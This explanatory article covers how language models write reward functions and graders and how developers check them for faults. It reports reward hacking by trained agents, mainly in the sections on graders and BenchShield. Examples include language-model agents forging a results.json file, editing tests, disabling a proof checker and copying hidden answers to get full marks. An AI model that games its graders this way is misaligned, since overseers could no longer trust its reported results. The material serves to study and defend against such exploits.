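# Validity Checks on Reward Code Written by Language Models

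## How language models write reward code, and how it goes wrong

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent, such as the controller of a simulated robot, acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. A reward function computes these numbers, and engineers have traditionally written it by hand. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models to do much of this writing. The model turns a sentence about the task into a reward program, which is executable code that scores each step or outcome of the agent's behaviour.

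A reward program written by a language model can crash or refer to a quantity that nothing measures. It can also run without error but reward behaviour that nobody wanted. Validity checks are tests that developers use to find these faults, preferably before starting a long training run.

### Reward and return in a small task

Suppose a wall divides a small grid into two rooms. The agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door in the wall and reach a goal square on the far side. The agent chooses its next action in each situation using a rule called a policy, and training changes that rule. After each step, the agent receives a number called the reward. The designers care only about reaching the goal, so the obvious reward is 1 on arrival and 0 at every other step. This is the task score, which they use to judge success.

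The return is the total reward over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. A reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal adds 0.99^20, or about 0.82, to the return at step 20 but only about 0.37 at step 100, so policies that reach the goal sooner earn higher returns.

But an untrained agent moves more or less at random and rarely reaches the key, door and goal in the right order. Until it does, every episode returns zero and the learning algorithm has nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore add a shaping reward, which is extra reward for progress along the way, such as picking up the key. Good shaping is hard to write. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error,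 and 89% said the results were sub-optimal. The paper presents a system, also called Eureka, that uses GPT-4 to design the rewards instead.

### The generate, train and revise loop

Eureka's two main inputs are a short task description, such as "to open the cabinet door", and the environment's source code without any existing reward function. A script trims the code to the parts that define the state and action variables. The language model then writes 16 candidate programs independently. Some do not run, but all 16 are unlikely to fail. If half of all attempts failed, the chance of all 16 failing would be about 1 in 65,000. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.

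A standard learning algorithm then trains policies on the working candidates, and the task score ranks the results. The language model receives the best program and a "reward reflection", a text summary of how the task score and each reward component changed during training. If a component stays flat, the learner could not optimise it as written, and the prompt suggests rescaling, rewriting or discarding it. When Ma and colleagues cut the feedback down to the task score alone, average normalised performance on one of their two benchmarks fell by 28.6%. The model then writes 16 revisions, and the cycle runs for five rounds. Eureka repeats the whole search five times per task, which makes 400 candidate programs, and each one that executes requires a training run. The final programs outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

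*Text2Reward*, also from 2023, follows the same cycle with more human involvement (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). An expert first describes the environment compactly as a set of Python classes. The language model uses that description to write a reward program, an interpreter runs it, and any error messages go back to the model for repair. After training, a user watches a video of the policy and types a comment in ordinary language, which becomes part of the next prompt. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated programs did about as well as expert-written ones, or better.

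Systems from 2026 keep this cycle and mostly change how the search proceeds or what information comes back from training. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the candidates in a search tree, so that a new program can draw on several earlier lines of development. *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) lets the language model use a restricted command line to inspect raw recordings of behaviour and start trial runs of its own drafts. GARDEN produces one program for a family of related scenarios. In two combat scenarios that the model had not seen while designing the reward, teams trained on GARDEN's program won 89.9% of battles on average, against 79.2% with Eureka-style feedback and 51.0% with the game's built-in reward.

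### Notation

Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, write the pieces of this loop in a compact form, which carries over to most of the systems here. (They say "sparse" where the formulas below say "task".) At each step the agent takes action a, and the environment moves from state s to state s'. The simulator may also expose further measurements, *info*. A fixed function φ turns all of this into a list of features:

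x = φ(s, a, s', info)

The reward program p reads the features and the task reward for that step, and returns a number, p(x, r_task). During training the agent receives

r_task + λp(x, r_task)

where λ, zero or greater, sets the weight of the shaping reward. When the designers compare candidates, they go by the return from r_task alone, so a policy gains nothing in the comparison by collecting shaping reward.

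The reward interface consists of φ and the functions and output range that the designers permit. p can use only the quantities that φ supplies. In the key task, φ might supply `holding_key`, `door_open`, `distance_to_goal` and `picked_up_key`. Computing `picked_up_key` requires both s and s', since it is true only if the agent holds the key in s' but not in s.

Some systems depart from the formula. Urgun lets the program keep a small memory between steps, which resets at the start of each episode. Eureka and Text2Reward train on the generated program alone, which is equivalent to dropping r_task from the sum. The policy then earns credit for the task only if the language model included a task reward in the program.

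### Two kinds of invalid program

Here is a candidate for the key task that is invalid because nobody can compute it:

```python
def p(x, r_task):
    return -0.1 * x["steps_to_door"]
```

The idea is sensible, but φ does not include `steps_to_door`, so Python stops with an error at the first step and the program is unimplementable. A subtler version of the same fault is to use a variable that is available in the simulator but that a physical robot has no sensor for. Such a program runs in simulation and fails only when the reward has to run on the robot.

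Xie and colleagues measured how often generated reward code fails to run. They read through 100 programs that GPT-4 had written without worked examples, ten for each of ten tasks, before any repair. Of these, 87 executed correctly. Six misused an attribute that belonged to a different class, three invented an attribute that did not exist, three had syntax or array-shape errors, and one imported the wrong package function. Repairing the code from its error messages brought the error rate close to zero. Eureka's prompt includes a rule meant to prevent such errors: "Under no circumstance can you introduce new input variables." The counts come from a 2023 model and newer ones may well do better, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, still name invalid code that crashes training as a reason for the extra analysis steps in their system.

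Now a candidate that runs:

```python
def p(x, r_task):
    return 0.5 if x["picked_up_key"] else 0.0
```

This program can reward the wrong behavior if the agent is able to drop the key, even though every variable exists, the output stays between 0 and 0.5, and picking up the key is part of the task. The agent can repeatedly pick up the key and drop it, collecting 0.5 every second step. Suppose an episode ends at the goal or after 100 steps, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 1. A policy that takes the key at step 6 and reaches the goal at step 20 earns a return of about 1.3. A policy that stands by the key and repeats the cycle until time runs out earns about 14.5 and never opens the door. Earning high reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking, and the drop-and-retrieve cycle is an exploit of this program.

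When λ is lowered to 0.1, each extra cycle still adds more to the return than the two-step delay in reaching the goal takes away, so the best policy repeats the cycle for most of the episode and walks to the goal just before time runs out. A designer who checks only whether the agent reached the goal will record a success. At λ = 0.01, the cycle is no longer worthwhile and the best policy goes straight to the goal, but the first pick-up then adds only 0.005, which is a weak signal for an agent that is just starting to learn. As written, p is computed from a single step, so it cannot distinguish the first pick-up from later ones. Adding memory would be a cleaner fix, because the program could then reward only the first pick-up.

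Xie and colleagues print the full history of a reward program for stacking one cube on another and letting go. The first version returned 5 when the upper cube was in place, still and released, and nearly 3 per step while the gripper held it there. The trained robot stacked the cube and never let go. Although releasing the cube successfully earned the most reward, opening the gripper lost about 2 of the 3 points unless the cube settled properly at once, and nothing in the program rewarded the attempt. After someone pointed this out in plain English, the language model added a separate bonus of 5 for releasing the cube, and the robot began to succeed some of the time. A fault like this quickly shows up as a low success rate.

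A task score can also miss the fault. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid instructed to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. Under a Eureka reward, the humanoid kicked or threw the package there. The benchmark counted this as a success because it measured where the package ended up, not how it got there. The paper's system adds a vision-language model that watches videos of the behaviour and reports which parts of the instruction the policy ignored. Over four humanoid tasks, it raised a rating of how well behaviour matched the instruction from 0.47 to 0.70, though its success rate was 0.42 against Eureka's 0.52. The ratings came from another vision-language model, GPT-4.1, which gives some advantage to a system that improves its rewards on such a model's advice. The evidence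 that the benchmark missed the kicking and throwing does not depend on those ratings.

### Graders for language-model agents

Reward programs are also used to train language models to act as agents. The task might be to fix a bug in a software project. The agent reads files, edits them and runs commands, perhaps for hours, and then signals that it is finished. A grader, also called a programmatic verifier, inspects the result and returns a number, often 1 if the project's tests pass and 0 if they do not. A language model can write the grader, just as it can write a shaping reward for a robot.

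In the notation above, x now describes the finished work and perhaps a log of the agent's actions. The training reward is usually just p(x), given once at the end of the episode. Because the agent gets no smaller rewards along the way, the key trick has no direct equivalent unless the grader gives partial credit that the agent can collect repeatedly. But one wrong verdict applies to the whole episode, so every action that led to it gets the credit.

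The other difference concerns what the agent can touch. A simulated robot affects its reward only by moving things in the simulated world, at least while the simulator works as intended. A language-model agent can often write to the same files that the grader reads. Consider this grader:

```python
def grade(workspace):
    report = json.load(open(workspace / "results.json"))
    return 1.0 if report["failed"] == 0 else 0.0
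```

The grader works if the test software writes accurate results to `results.json`. But if the agent can write to that folder after the tests have run, it can create the file itself, record a passing result and leave the bug unfixed. An agent that can edit the tests can similarly make them pass without fixing the bug. Other graders cannot work as written, for instance because they look for an output file that the instructions never mentioned or call an online service that the training machines cannot reach. If a grader treats every such error as a failure, it will give even correct work a zero each time, and the task will look very hard in the training logs.

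For a robot, designers usually have a task score written separately from the reward program, and they can compare the two. For an agent, the grader is often the only measure of success. An agent that forges `results.json` gets full marks in training and in any evaluation that reuses the grader. Finding the forgery requires a person to read the work, or a second check that the agent cannot write to.

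## Which signals a reward program may read

In the examples so far, `steps_to_door` failed because nothing supplied it, and `results.json` failed because the agent could write to it. Developers can look for both faults before running any code. They go through the reward interface one variable at a time and ask four questions:

1. Does the signal exist in the interface?
2. Can anything measure it in the place where the reward program runs?
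3. Can the policy observe it?
4. Can the agent change it without doing the task?

### One signal, four answers

Suppose a robot arm has to reach behind a screen and slide a cup onto a marked spot. The arm's camera cannot see past the screen. A language model proposes this reward:

```python
def p(x, r_task):
    return -x["cup_to_mark"]
```

Here `cup_to_mark` is the true distance in metres between the cup and the mark. The program can read it only if φ, the function that supplies the features, returns it. A simulator stores the coordinates of every object, so an engineer can add this distance to φ in a line or two. Until then, the program fails in the same way as the one that read `steps_to_door`.

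The simulator can measure the distance `cup_to_mark`, but on a physical arm no sensor can detect what is happening behind the screen. A signal is implementable if it exists in the interface and the program can compute it wherever the reward has to run, so `cup_to_mark` is implementable in simulation but not on the arm. It is also a privileged variable, meaning a quantity that is available in the simulator but that the deployed robot's sensors do not measure.

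Whether the reward program may read the distance is a separate question from whether the policy can observe it. The reward goes to the learning algorithm, while the policy chooses actions from its own sensor readings, so training can reward the arm for reducing a distance that the policy never receives. But this can make the task much harder to learn. If the cup stands on the left in one episode and on the right in the next, and the sensor readings are identical, the policy has to act the same way in both. It might learn to sweep the arm sideways until resistance in the joints indicates contact with the cup. Without such a clue, it can only learn whatever works best on average. Rewriting the reward program will not fix this, because the problem is missing sensor information.

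The last question is whether the arm can reduce the distance without doing the task. In the simulator, the cup's coordinates change only when the cup moves, so the arm cannot fake the distance. It can still knock the cup over and push it to the mark on its side, much as the simulated humanoid kicked its package to the goal. If the engineers want the reward to run on the real arm, they might put a coloured sticker on the cup and mount a second camera behind the screen. The program then reads an estimated distance from the mark to whatever the camera identifies as the sticker. If the sticker comes off on the gripper, the arm can hold it over the mark and collect the full reward with the cup somewhere else. Making a privileged variable measurable can therefore make it easier to exploit, so designers need to ask about tampering again whenever a variable's source changes.

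### Privileged variables in simulation and on hardware

A reward program may use privileged variables if it runs only in the simulator. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) took this approach when extending Eureka to physical robots. GPT-4 wrote the reward program and chose how widely the simulator should vary friction, mass and other physical settings. This variation, known as domain randomisation, makes a policy less dependent on the exact physics of one simulator. All policy training took place in simulation, and the policies then ran on the robots without further learning, so the robots did not need the reward program.

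One of their tasks resembles the hidden cup. A robot hand with three fingers and a thumb had to turn a cube as far as it could in 20 seconds. The policy received the hand's 16 joint angles and their recent history, but not the cube's position or orientation. A simulator has that information, and a simulated rotation score has to use it. On the real hand, the best of 16 policies turned the cube by 9.39 radians on average, compared with 3.24 for a policy trained on a reward and settings designed by people. The average over all 16 was 4.67 radians, and those policies tended to drop the cube earlier. The researchers identified the best policy by testing all 16 on the hand, so the average is a fairer guide to what one attempt would produce.

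For walking, a teacher policy first trained in simulation with privileged information and then supervised a student policy that used only the sensors available on the real robot.

A reward that reads accurate simulator variables may still fail on a robot. Ma and colleagues point out that a policy can often raise its simulated score by overworking the motors, so a search that ranks rewards by that score will favour programs with no penalty for high torque. They added instructions about safety and smooth movement to the prompt. They then compared policies on a real four-legged robot, first without domain randomisation. A policy trained on a plain Eureka reward made no forward progress, while one trained on the reward from the safety prompt walked at 1.21 metres per second. The language model had the same environment code in both cases, but the prompt changed how it used the variables. Adding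 domain randomisation raised the average speed to 1.66 metres per second.

Privileged variables are not legitimate when a robot learns on hardware, because the reward program must return a number at every step on the physical machine, where it has no access to coordinates that only a simulator has. The same problem arises if a policy trained in simulation continues to adapt after deployment. Engineers can install extra instruments for training, like the camera behind the screen. They can also reward a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. For the cup, the proxy might be pressure on the gripper pads, but that pressure rises whether the arm touches the cup or leans on the screen.

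Scoring a whole trial on hardware is much easier than computing a reward at every step. DrEureka measured walking speed and distance along a five-metre track. Two of its baselines used such real-world scores between rounds to adjust the simulator's physics. These baselines still trained their policies in simulation, so their rewards could also use privileged variables.

### How Text2Touch divides simulator knowledge from sensor input

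The more recent *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same arrangement but has many more variables to manage. It used language models to write rewards for a four-fingered hand with touch sensors. The hand had to rotate an object around three axes, with the palm facing up or down, without dropping it.

According to the code in the paper, the reward programs could read the object's true position, orientation and velocity as well as touch, though the title might suggest that the rewards depend only on touch. A teacher policy, which also had privileged information, trained on these rewards in simulation. The researchers then recorded the teacher's behaviour and trained a student to imitate it by minimising the squared difference between their actions at each step. The student received only joint readings and touch. This stage uses no reward program, so it did not matter that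 touch sensors alone could not supply the reward's inputs.

| Quantity | Reward program | Teacher policy | Student policy and real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint positions | yes | yes | yes |
| Fingertip contact | yes | yes | yes |
| Object position and orientation | yes | yes | no |
| Object mass and dimensions | no | yes | no |

The teacher policy receives the object's mass and dimensions, but the reward program does not. This is not a problem, because the reward program needs only the signals that distinguish good behaviour from bad, while the policy also needs information that helps it choose its next action.

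Fingertip contact appears in every column, but the simulator and the real hand measure it differently. The simulator treats fingers and objects as rigid bodies and registers a contact when the force passes a threshold. The real sensors detect contact with cameras and give a smoother signal. Field and colleagues suggest that this difference helped their policies, which dropped objects sooner than the human-designed baseline in simulation but held them longer on the real hand. The three policies they tested on the hand averaged between 1.18 and 1.37 full rotations per trial, compared with 0.99 for the baseline. Such a mismatch could just as easily hurt another policy, so a shared variable name is weak evidence that two signals agree.

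One of the printed reward programs, written by the model DeepSeek-R1, shows why each variable is worth checking separately. It gives up to 3 for bringing the object close to its target pose and up to 2 for having exactly two fingertips in contact, which a hand can do without turning the object. But in the training log that follows the program, the contact term averaged 0.27 and the success bonus 2.01, so the policy did not get most of its reward from contact. The contact term would be a more serious problem in a program with a smaller success bonus.

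### Listing every variable in the prompt

Eureka's original tasks had about ten variables each, while the Text2Touch environment has more than 70. When Field and colleagues used Eureka's prompt there, the language models often wrote programs with syntax errors or the wrong variable types. That prompt includes the source code but only a generic example of a function signature, the line that names a function's inputs, so the model has to work out which variables to declare and their types. Field and colleagues replaced the generic example with a signature that lists every available variable with its type, such as `kp_dist: float` and `obj_base_pos: torch.Tensor`, so the model can copy the inputs it needs.

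Eureka adds a fixed bonus for success after the generated program has run. Text2Touch instead gives the program the success bonus and a penalty for ending early as additional inputs, so the program can scale them to match its other terms. The language model that writes the program is not given the conditions that trigger the bonus or the penalty.

Five language models wrote 100 reward programs under each of four prompts. The table gives the solve rate, which is how often a policy got past the first small target rotation in an episode.

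| Model | Original prompt | Full signature only | Bonus and penalty only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 31% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

The full signature had no effect by itself. When the program could also scale the bonus and penalty, the signature made a large difference for three models and none for the other two. A solve rate does not distinguish programs that crash from programs that run but teach the wrong thing, so it cannot show how many code failures the signature prevented.

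Field and colleagues write that the signature "greatly decreased code failures", but they don't give a figure for the decrease. They report how often each model's code ran: 45% of the time for Llama 3.1, 63% for GPT-4o, 76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 92% for o3-mini and 93% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates show differences between models, not between prompts. The two highest are for the two models trained to reason at length before answering, so the signature may matter less for newer models, most of which work this way. Including it still takes almost no effort, and automatic checks can compare a program against it to catch calls to fields that do not exist.

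Although the models had more than 70 variables available, the best program from each used between 5 and 12. The human-designed reward used 66.

### Choosing a smaller set of variables

If a good reward needs only a few variables, the search has to find the right ones. Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) treat this as a separate problem in *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*. They define the reward observation space as the set of variables that a reward program uses and the operations it performs on them.

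When Eureka's best program from one round is mediocre, the language model tends to write more like it in the next. Heng and colleagues keep a table across all rounds that records, for each variable in the environment, how many programs have used it and how much it has contributed to success. The system divides each program's success rate equally among the variables that program reads. If a program reads `hand_position` and `block_position` and its policy succeeds 60% of the time, each variable gains 0.3. Failed runs add nothing. The prompt encourages the model to prefer variables with high contributions and few uses.

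The search then alternates between choosing variables and choosing operations. In odd-numbered rounds, the model is asked to use different variables from those in the current best program. In even-numbered rounds, it is asked to keep the variables and calculate new things with them. If the best program's success rate is below a threshold, however, even-numbered rounds change the variables too. The threshold for each task is the average success rate of 16 rewards that the model wrote independently.

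Heng and colleagues compared this method with Eureka on 20 simulated tasks for a pair of robot hands, using GPT-4 and the same search budget for both. The method did better on nine tasks, about the same on five and slightly worse on six. They attribute the losses to thresholds that were too high, which made the search keep swapping variables when it should have been refining calculations. With a fixed threshold of 0.1, the method scored 0.54 against Eureka's 0.50 on one of those six tasks and 1.00 against 0.96 on another. Both margins are small, and the fixed threshold still needs to be tested on new tasks, because the method had already lost on these.

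The evidence for the table itself is somewhat better. Adding it to a version without one raised success on a door-closing task from 0.37 to 0.59, and it brought more consistent gains across the four tasks in that comparison than rewriting the task description did. The experiments left out nine simpler tasks from Eureka's tests, partly because those tasks have few variables to choose from. The results therefore apply to environments with a large interface, where choosing variables should also matter most.

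Dividing credit equally is crude, since an irrelevant variable gains as much as the one that raised the task score. A more serious limitation for validity checks is that the table measures only contribution to that score. In the key task with λ set to 0.1, the policy that kept picking up and dropping the key still reached the goal every time. Its reward program reads only `picked_up_key`, so that variable would receive the full credit of 1.0 even though it makes the exploit possible.

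### Removing event descriptions from the interface

A variable can also mislead the language model that writes the program. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid puzzles. One environment, DoorKey-8×8, is a version of the key task. Another, KeyCorridor, has a similar sequence of steps in a corridor with rooms.

The policy in these puzzles receives a 7×7 view of nearby squares. The reward program can also read the agent's position, what it is carrying, the step count and a field named `event_text`, which describes in words what has just happened. A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote each reward program and revised it up to three times after short training runs. To see what `event_text` contributed, the researchers ran an ablation in which they deleted it from the prompt and from the data the program received.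 They ran five random seeds for each version.

Removing the event descriptions lowered success on DoorKey-8×8 by 2.2 percentage points, which is within the noise. The program can detect a pick-up without them from a change in what the agent is carrying, such as from nothing to a yellow key. On KeyCorridor, success was 86.8% without the descriptions and 55.2% with them. After reading the generated programs, Wang and colleagues suggest that some descriptions described progress on irrelevant objects and led the model to write rewards that were too specific. An agent can trigger such an event without getting closer to the goal, so a reward for it fails the check on whether an agent can change a signal without doing the task.

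The 32-point gap on KeyCorridor between the two groups of five runs could easily be chance. The language model wrote new rewards for each version, so the groups differ in more than the missing field. Averages also varied widely with the same interface. The paper's main experiment, which included event descriptions, reached 86.7% on KeyCorridor over ten seeds, but three smaller reruns of that setup, made for other comparisons, averaged 71%, 53% and 40%. The weaker conclusion that the model can do without event descriptions has better support, because performance stayed high on both tasks without them.

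### Tracing what a grader reads

The same four questions apply to graders for language-model agents, but the preferred answer to one changes. A robot usually benefits when its policy can observe the quantity that earns reward. But a grader may compare an agent's work with hidden tests or a reference answer, which the agent can copy if it can read them. Designers therefore have to check which of the grader's inputs the agent can see as well as which it can change.

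This is difficult to do by hand when a task includes many files, scripts and network connections. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that traces these routes automatically. The system is designed for benchmarks, where the reward is a test score, but a route that lets an agent cheat in a benchmark would also let it cheat in training with the same grader.

BenchShield first inspects the task's files and configuration and lists everything that could affect the reward. It then assigns each item an owner, such as the grading side for hidden test answers or the agent for its own working files. The task's author fills in what the system cannot infer, such as which file the agent is supposed to submit. BenchShield uses this information to build a graph whose nodes are files and components and whose edges are operations such as reading, writing and submitting.

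The next step uses taint analysis, a technique from computer security that attaches a label to a source and follows it everywhere the data can flow. BenchShield uses labels for four kinds of influence:

- control by the agent
- protected information, such as hidden answers
- failures, such as a crash or timeout
- state left over from an earlier run

The system reports a path whenever a label reaches a place where it should not be. For instance, protected information should not reach the agent, and a crash should not lead to a passing score. In the `results.json` grader, the agent can write to a file that belongs to the grading side, so the label for agent control passes from the agent to the file and then to the grader. The analysis reports this path before any agent has attempted the task.

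An agent can exploit some graders through a file it is allowed to submit. In one task, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language whose software checks mathematical proofs. The agent submitted an invalid proof along with a setting that disabled part of the checker. Although the grader rebuilt the project from scratch in an isolated environment, it applied the submission as instructed and gave full marks. BenchShield's analysis catches this exploit because it traces the agent's control from the submitted code into the rebuild and reports that nothing restricts what the submission may contain.

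Zheng and colleagues tested the analysis on tasks from three benchmarks where reviewers had already identified exploits in recorded runs. Using only the task files, it recovered 77% to 100% of the complete exploit chains, depending on the benchmark. BenchJack, an existing scanner, recovered 23% to 94% on the same tasks with the same language model. These percentages cover exploits that agents had already carried out, so they are little guide to how well either tool finds exploits that no agent has tried.

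The analysis also assumes that the operating system and the container software enforce the permissions they report. Zheng and colleagues checked their rules with a formal model, which can show that the rules exclude the bad states they define, but not that a particular machine follows them. Language models help label files whose purpose is unclear from the code. These models may add possible paths to the graph but may not delete any that the system found by reading the files, which limits the harm from a mistaken label.

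Even with correct labels, static analysis can only describe what could happen. Before a run, nobody knows what the agent will write in its files, which websites it will contact or whether the grader will crash. The analysis also cannot establish that an agent used a path the analysis found. BenchShield therefore also records events during each run, and Zheng and colleagues report that this part of the system identified reward hacking with 96% accuracy.

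Another of their tasks shows why a description of possible paths is not enough. Agents were allowed to use the internet to work out which records in a telecom dataset referred to the same entity. One agent wrote a program that grouped the records using the data it had received. Another found the task's public source repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format. Both received full marks. The static analysis can report that the answers are reachable, but this is true of both runs. The copied file had the right name and format and came through the permitted route, so detecting the cheating required finding out where the answers came from.

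## Checks on the code and its output

A reward program that reads only suitable signals can still divide by zero, return the wrong number of values or give the same step different scores. Developers can find many of these faults in seconds by running the program on made-up inputs or by having another program read its code. Urgun and Gungor combine several such tests into what they call a validity envelope, a set of conditions that every reward program must meet before a policy trains on it.

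They tested their system in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two agents make soup together in episodes of 200 steps. Both agents receive a reward of 20 for each soup delivered and nothing otherwise. The reward program adds a separate shaping reward for each agent.

### One program through the validity envelope

Here is an invented first draft for this kitchen:

```python
def p(x, r_task):
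    total = random.gauss(0, 0.01)
    for i in range(2):
        if x["picked_up_plate"][i]:
            total += 0.5
        total += 0.1 / x["steps_to_pot"][i]
    return total
```

It rewards the cooks for fetching plates and staying near the pot, and it adds a little noise, perhaps to encourage exploration.

A reward program must accept the agreed inputs and return the agreed outputs. This draft returns the sum of the two cooks' rewards as one number, but training needs a separate number for each cook. The training code might crash, but numerical libraries often copy a single number to fill a longer array. Each cook would then receive the sum and earn credit for plates that the other one fetched. Running the program once on a made-up step and counting the outputs is enough to find the mistake.

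The same inputs must also produce the same output, and the call to `random.gauss` breaks this rule. Noise this small would hardly affect learning. More noise would make the result of a training run depend more on luck, and nobody could recompute a reward from the logs to find out why a policy behaved as it did. The rule also excludes a counter stored in a global variable, which could carry over from one episode to the next. A program can still have memory if it receives the memory as an input and returns the updated version. Wang and colleagues do this with a dictionary called `state`, which starts empty in each episode.

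When a cook stands next to the pot, `steps_to_pot` is 0 and the code divides by zero. Python stops with an error if the value is an ordinary number, while the numerical library NumPy returns infinity and continues. The envelope therefore clips outputs, replacing any value beyond an upper or lower limit with that limit, so that one extreme step doesn't swamp the task reward. NumPy's clipping function leaves NaN ("not a number") unchanged, which is the result of calculations such as zero divided by zero. A single NaN can spread through the whole policy network during training, so it is worth testing separately that every output is finite.

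The program must also handle missing measurements. A simulator might report `picked_up_plate` only on steps when somebody picks up a plate, and the draft would then crash on every other step.

As in Text2Reward, the language model repairs syntax and runtime errors from the error message, but only a fixed number of times, so that a hopeless draft cannot use up the budget. After repairs, the program might look like this:

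```python
def p(x, r_task):
    picked = x.get("picked_up_plate", [False, False])
    steps = x.get("steps_to_pot", [20, 20])
    r = [0.0, 0.0]
    for i in range(2):
        if picked[i]:
            r[i] += 0.5
        r[i] += 0.1 / (1 + steps[i])
    return [min(max(v, -1.0), 1.0) for v in r]
```

Urgun and Gungor do not give their clipping range, so the limits of −1 and 1 are only an example.

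The `get` calls return a default value when a field is missing, which satisfies the envelope but can hide a mistake. If the model had written `picked_plate`, a field that does not exist, the first draft would have crashed and revealed the error. The repaired version would use the default at every step and never give the bonus. A safer check compares each field name with the full list in the interface and allows defaults only for names on that list.

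Repair carries a similar risk. The easiest way to fix an error about `picked_up_plate` is to delete the lines that use it, but the program that then runs no longer rewards fetching plates. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* that a model may change a program's logic this way. Their system runs each new program briefly and, if it fails, discards it and has the model write a new one. Xie and colleagues report a near-zero error rate after repair, but that rate doesn't measure whether the repaired programs still rewarded what their first drafts were meant to reward.

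### Whether the envelope prevents reward hacking

Urgun and Gungor write that the envelope also mitigates "exploitable proxy behaviors". The repaired kitchen program meets every condition they list, yet it allows the same exploit as the key program, with a plate in place of the key, because none of the conditions concerns which behaviour earns the reward. A cook can earn 50 over an episode this way, as much as two and a half soups, if λ is 1 and later rewards count in full. A cook who only stands beside the pot earns 20, the value of one soup. A skilled pair would do better by cooking, but a pair that has never delivered a soup may learn to shuffle plates first.

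Clipping weakens one kind of exploit. If a robot's reward is 1 divided by its distance from an object, the robot can collect a very large reward by hovering very close to the object, and an upper limit on the reward removes most of that gain. But the limit applies to each step separately. With a limit of 1, a cook could still collect 200 in an episode, as much as it would get for ten soups.

The paper does not compare training with and without the envelope or report how many programs the envelope rejected. The chosen programs led to more soups than the task reward alone, but the system also selected programs by how many soups their policies delivered. That selection would filter out harmful exploits even without the envelope.

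A Minecraft system provides more direct evidence that limits on the output leave exploits in place. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Auto MC-Reward*, had GPT-4 write one function for final success or serious failure and another for progress along the way. Only the sign of each result counted:

reward = sgn(sparse) + 0.1 × sgn(dense)

Here "sparse" is the success-or-failure function and "dense" is the progress function. The total can take only nine values, from −1.1 to 1.1. GPT-4 also reviewed the code for up to three rounds, looking for errors and checking that the program matched the reasoning in its comments.

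The agents still found exploits. One that was supposed to search for diamonds moved back and forth because the program rewarded movement. The next version rewarded reaching unvisited locations instead. After a later revision penalised lava in the field of view, the agent looked up or down to keep it out of sight and stopped exploring properly. A further revision restricted the camera angle, and the agent learned to turn away from lava and continue the search. The system found these faults by analysing recordings of trained agents, after its code review had passed the programs. An episode of the diamond search could last 60,000 steps, so a progress reward of 0.1 per step could add up to 6,000 before discounting, compared with 1 for success.

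### Reading the code as a syntax tree

Running a program on invented inputs tests only the lines those inputs reach. A static check reads the code without running it, so it can cover branches that a short test would miss. Most static checks work on a syntax tree, which represents a program as nested parts. In the first kitchen draft, `0.1 / x["steps_to_pot"][i]` becomes a division with two parts, the constant 0.1 and a lookup of the field `steps_to_pot` for cook `i`.

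A check for unsafe division visits every division in the syntax tree and reports any whose denominator might be zero. A check for invented fields collects every name that the program looks up in `x` and compares these names with the interface. A check for randomness can search the tree for only calls to the `random` module, whereas a search of the raw text for "random" would also match the word in comments.

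*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) describes 29 checks of this kind in eight categories and applies them to controllers for a simulated steel mill. At each pass through the rollers, a controller sets how much to thin a hot slab, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The controllers output actions rather than rewards, but most of the categories also apply to reward code.

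| Category | Checks | Faults in a controller | Similar fault in a reward program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 4 | Wrong signature, missing return, global variables | The same |
| Security | 6 | Imports, `eval` or `exec`, file access | The same |
| Allowed actions | 3 | Ignoring the list of permitted actions | None |
| Bounds | 3 | Output outside its permitted range | Missing clipping |
| Division | 2 | A denominator that might be zero | The same |
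| Inputs | 4 | Ignoring an important measurement | Ignoring the field that shows progress |
| Return paths | 3 | A branch that returns too few values | No reward for one of the agents |
| Control logic | 4 | The same action in every situation | The same reward for every step |

After these checks, Siboni and colleagues use interval analysis, which follows ranges of values through the arithmetic. If `steps_to_pot` lies between 0 and 20 in the kitchen, the denominator in the repaired program lies between 1 and 21, and the reward for being near the pot lies between about 0.005 and 0.1. With the plate bonus, the total is at most 0.6, so the program can never reach its clipping limit of 1. For the first draft, the same analysis reports that the denominator can be zero.

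The full audit also tries to prove some properties mathematically and runs each controller on 207 test inputs. It takes a median of 0.05 seconds per controller, far less than a training run. Siboni and colleagues applied it to 174 generated controllers and found many warnings but no errors. 45% of the controllers contained a division without a guard against zero. Controllers with more warnings performed slightly better on average, partly because better controllers were longer, which gave the checks more code to flag. A developer who chose the programs with the fewest warnings would therefore tend to choose worse ones.

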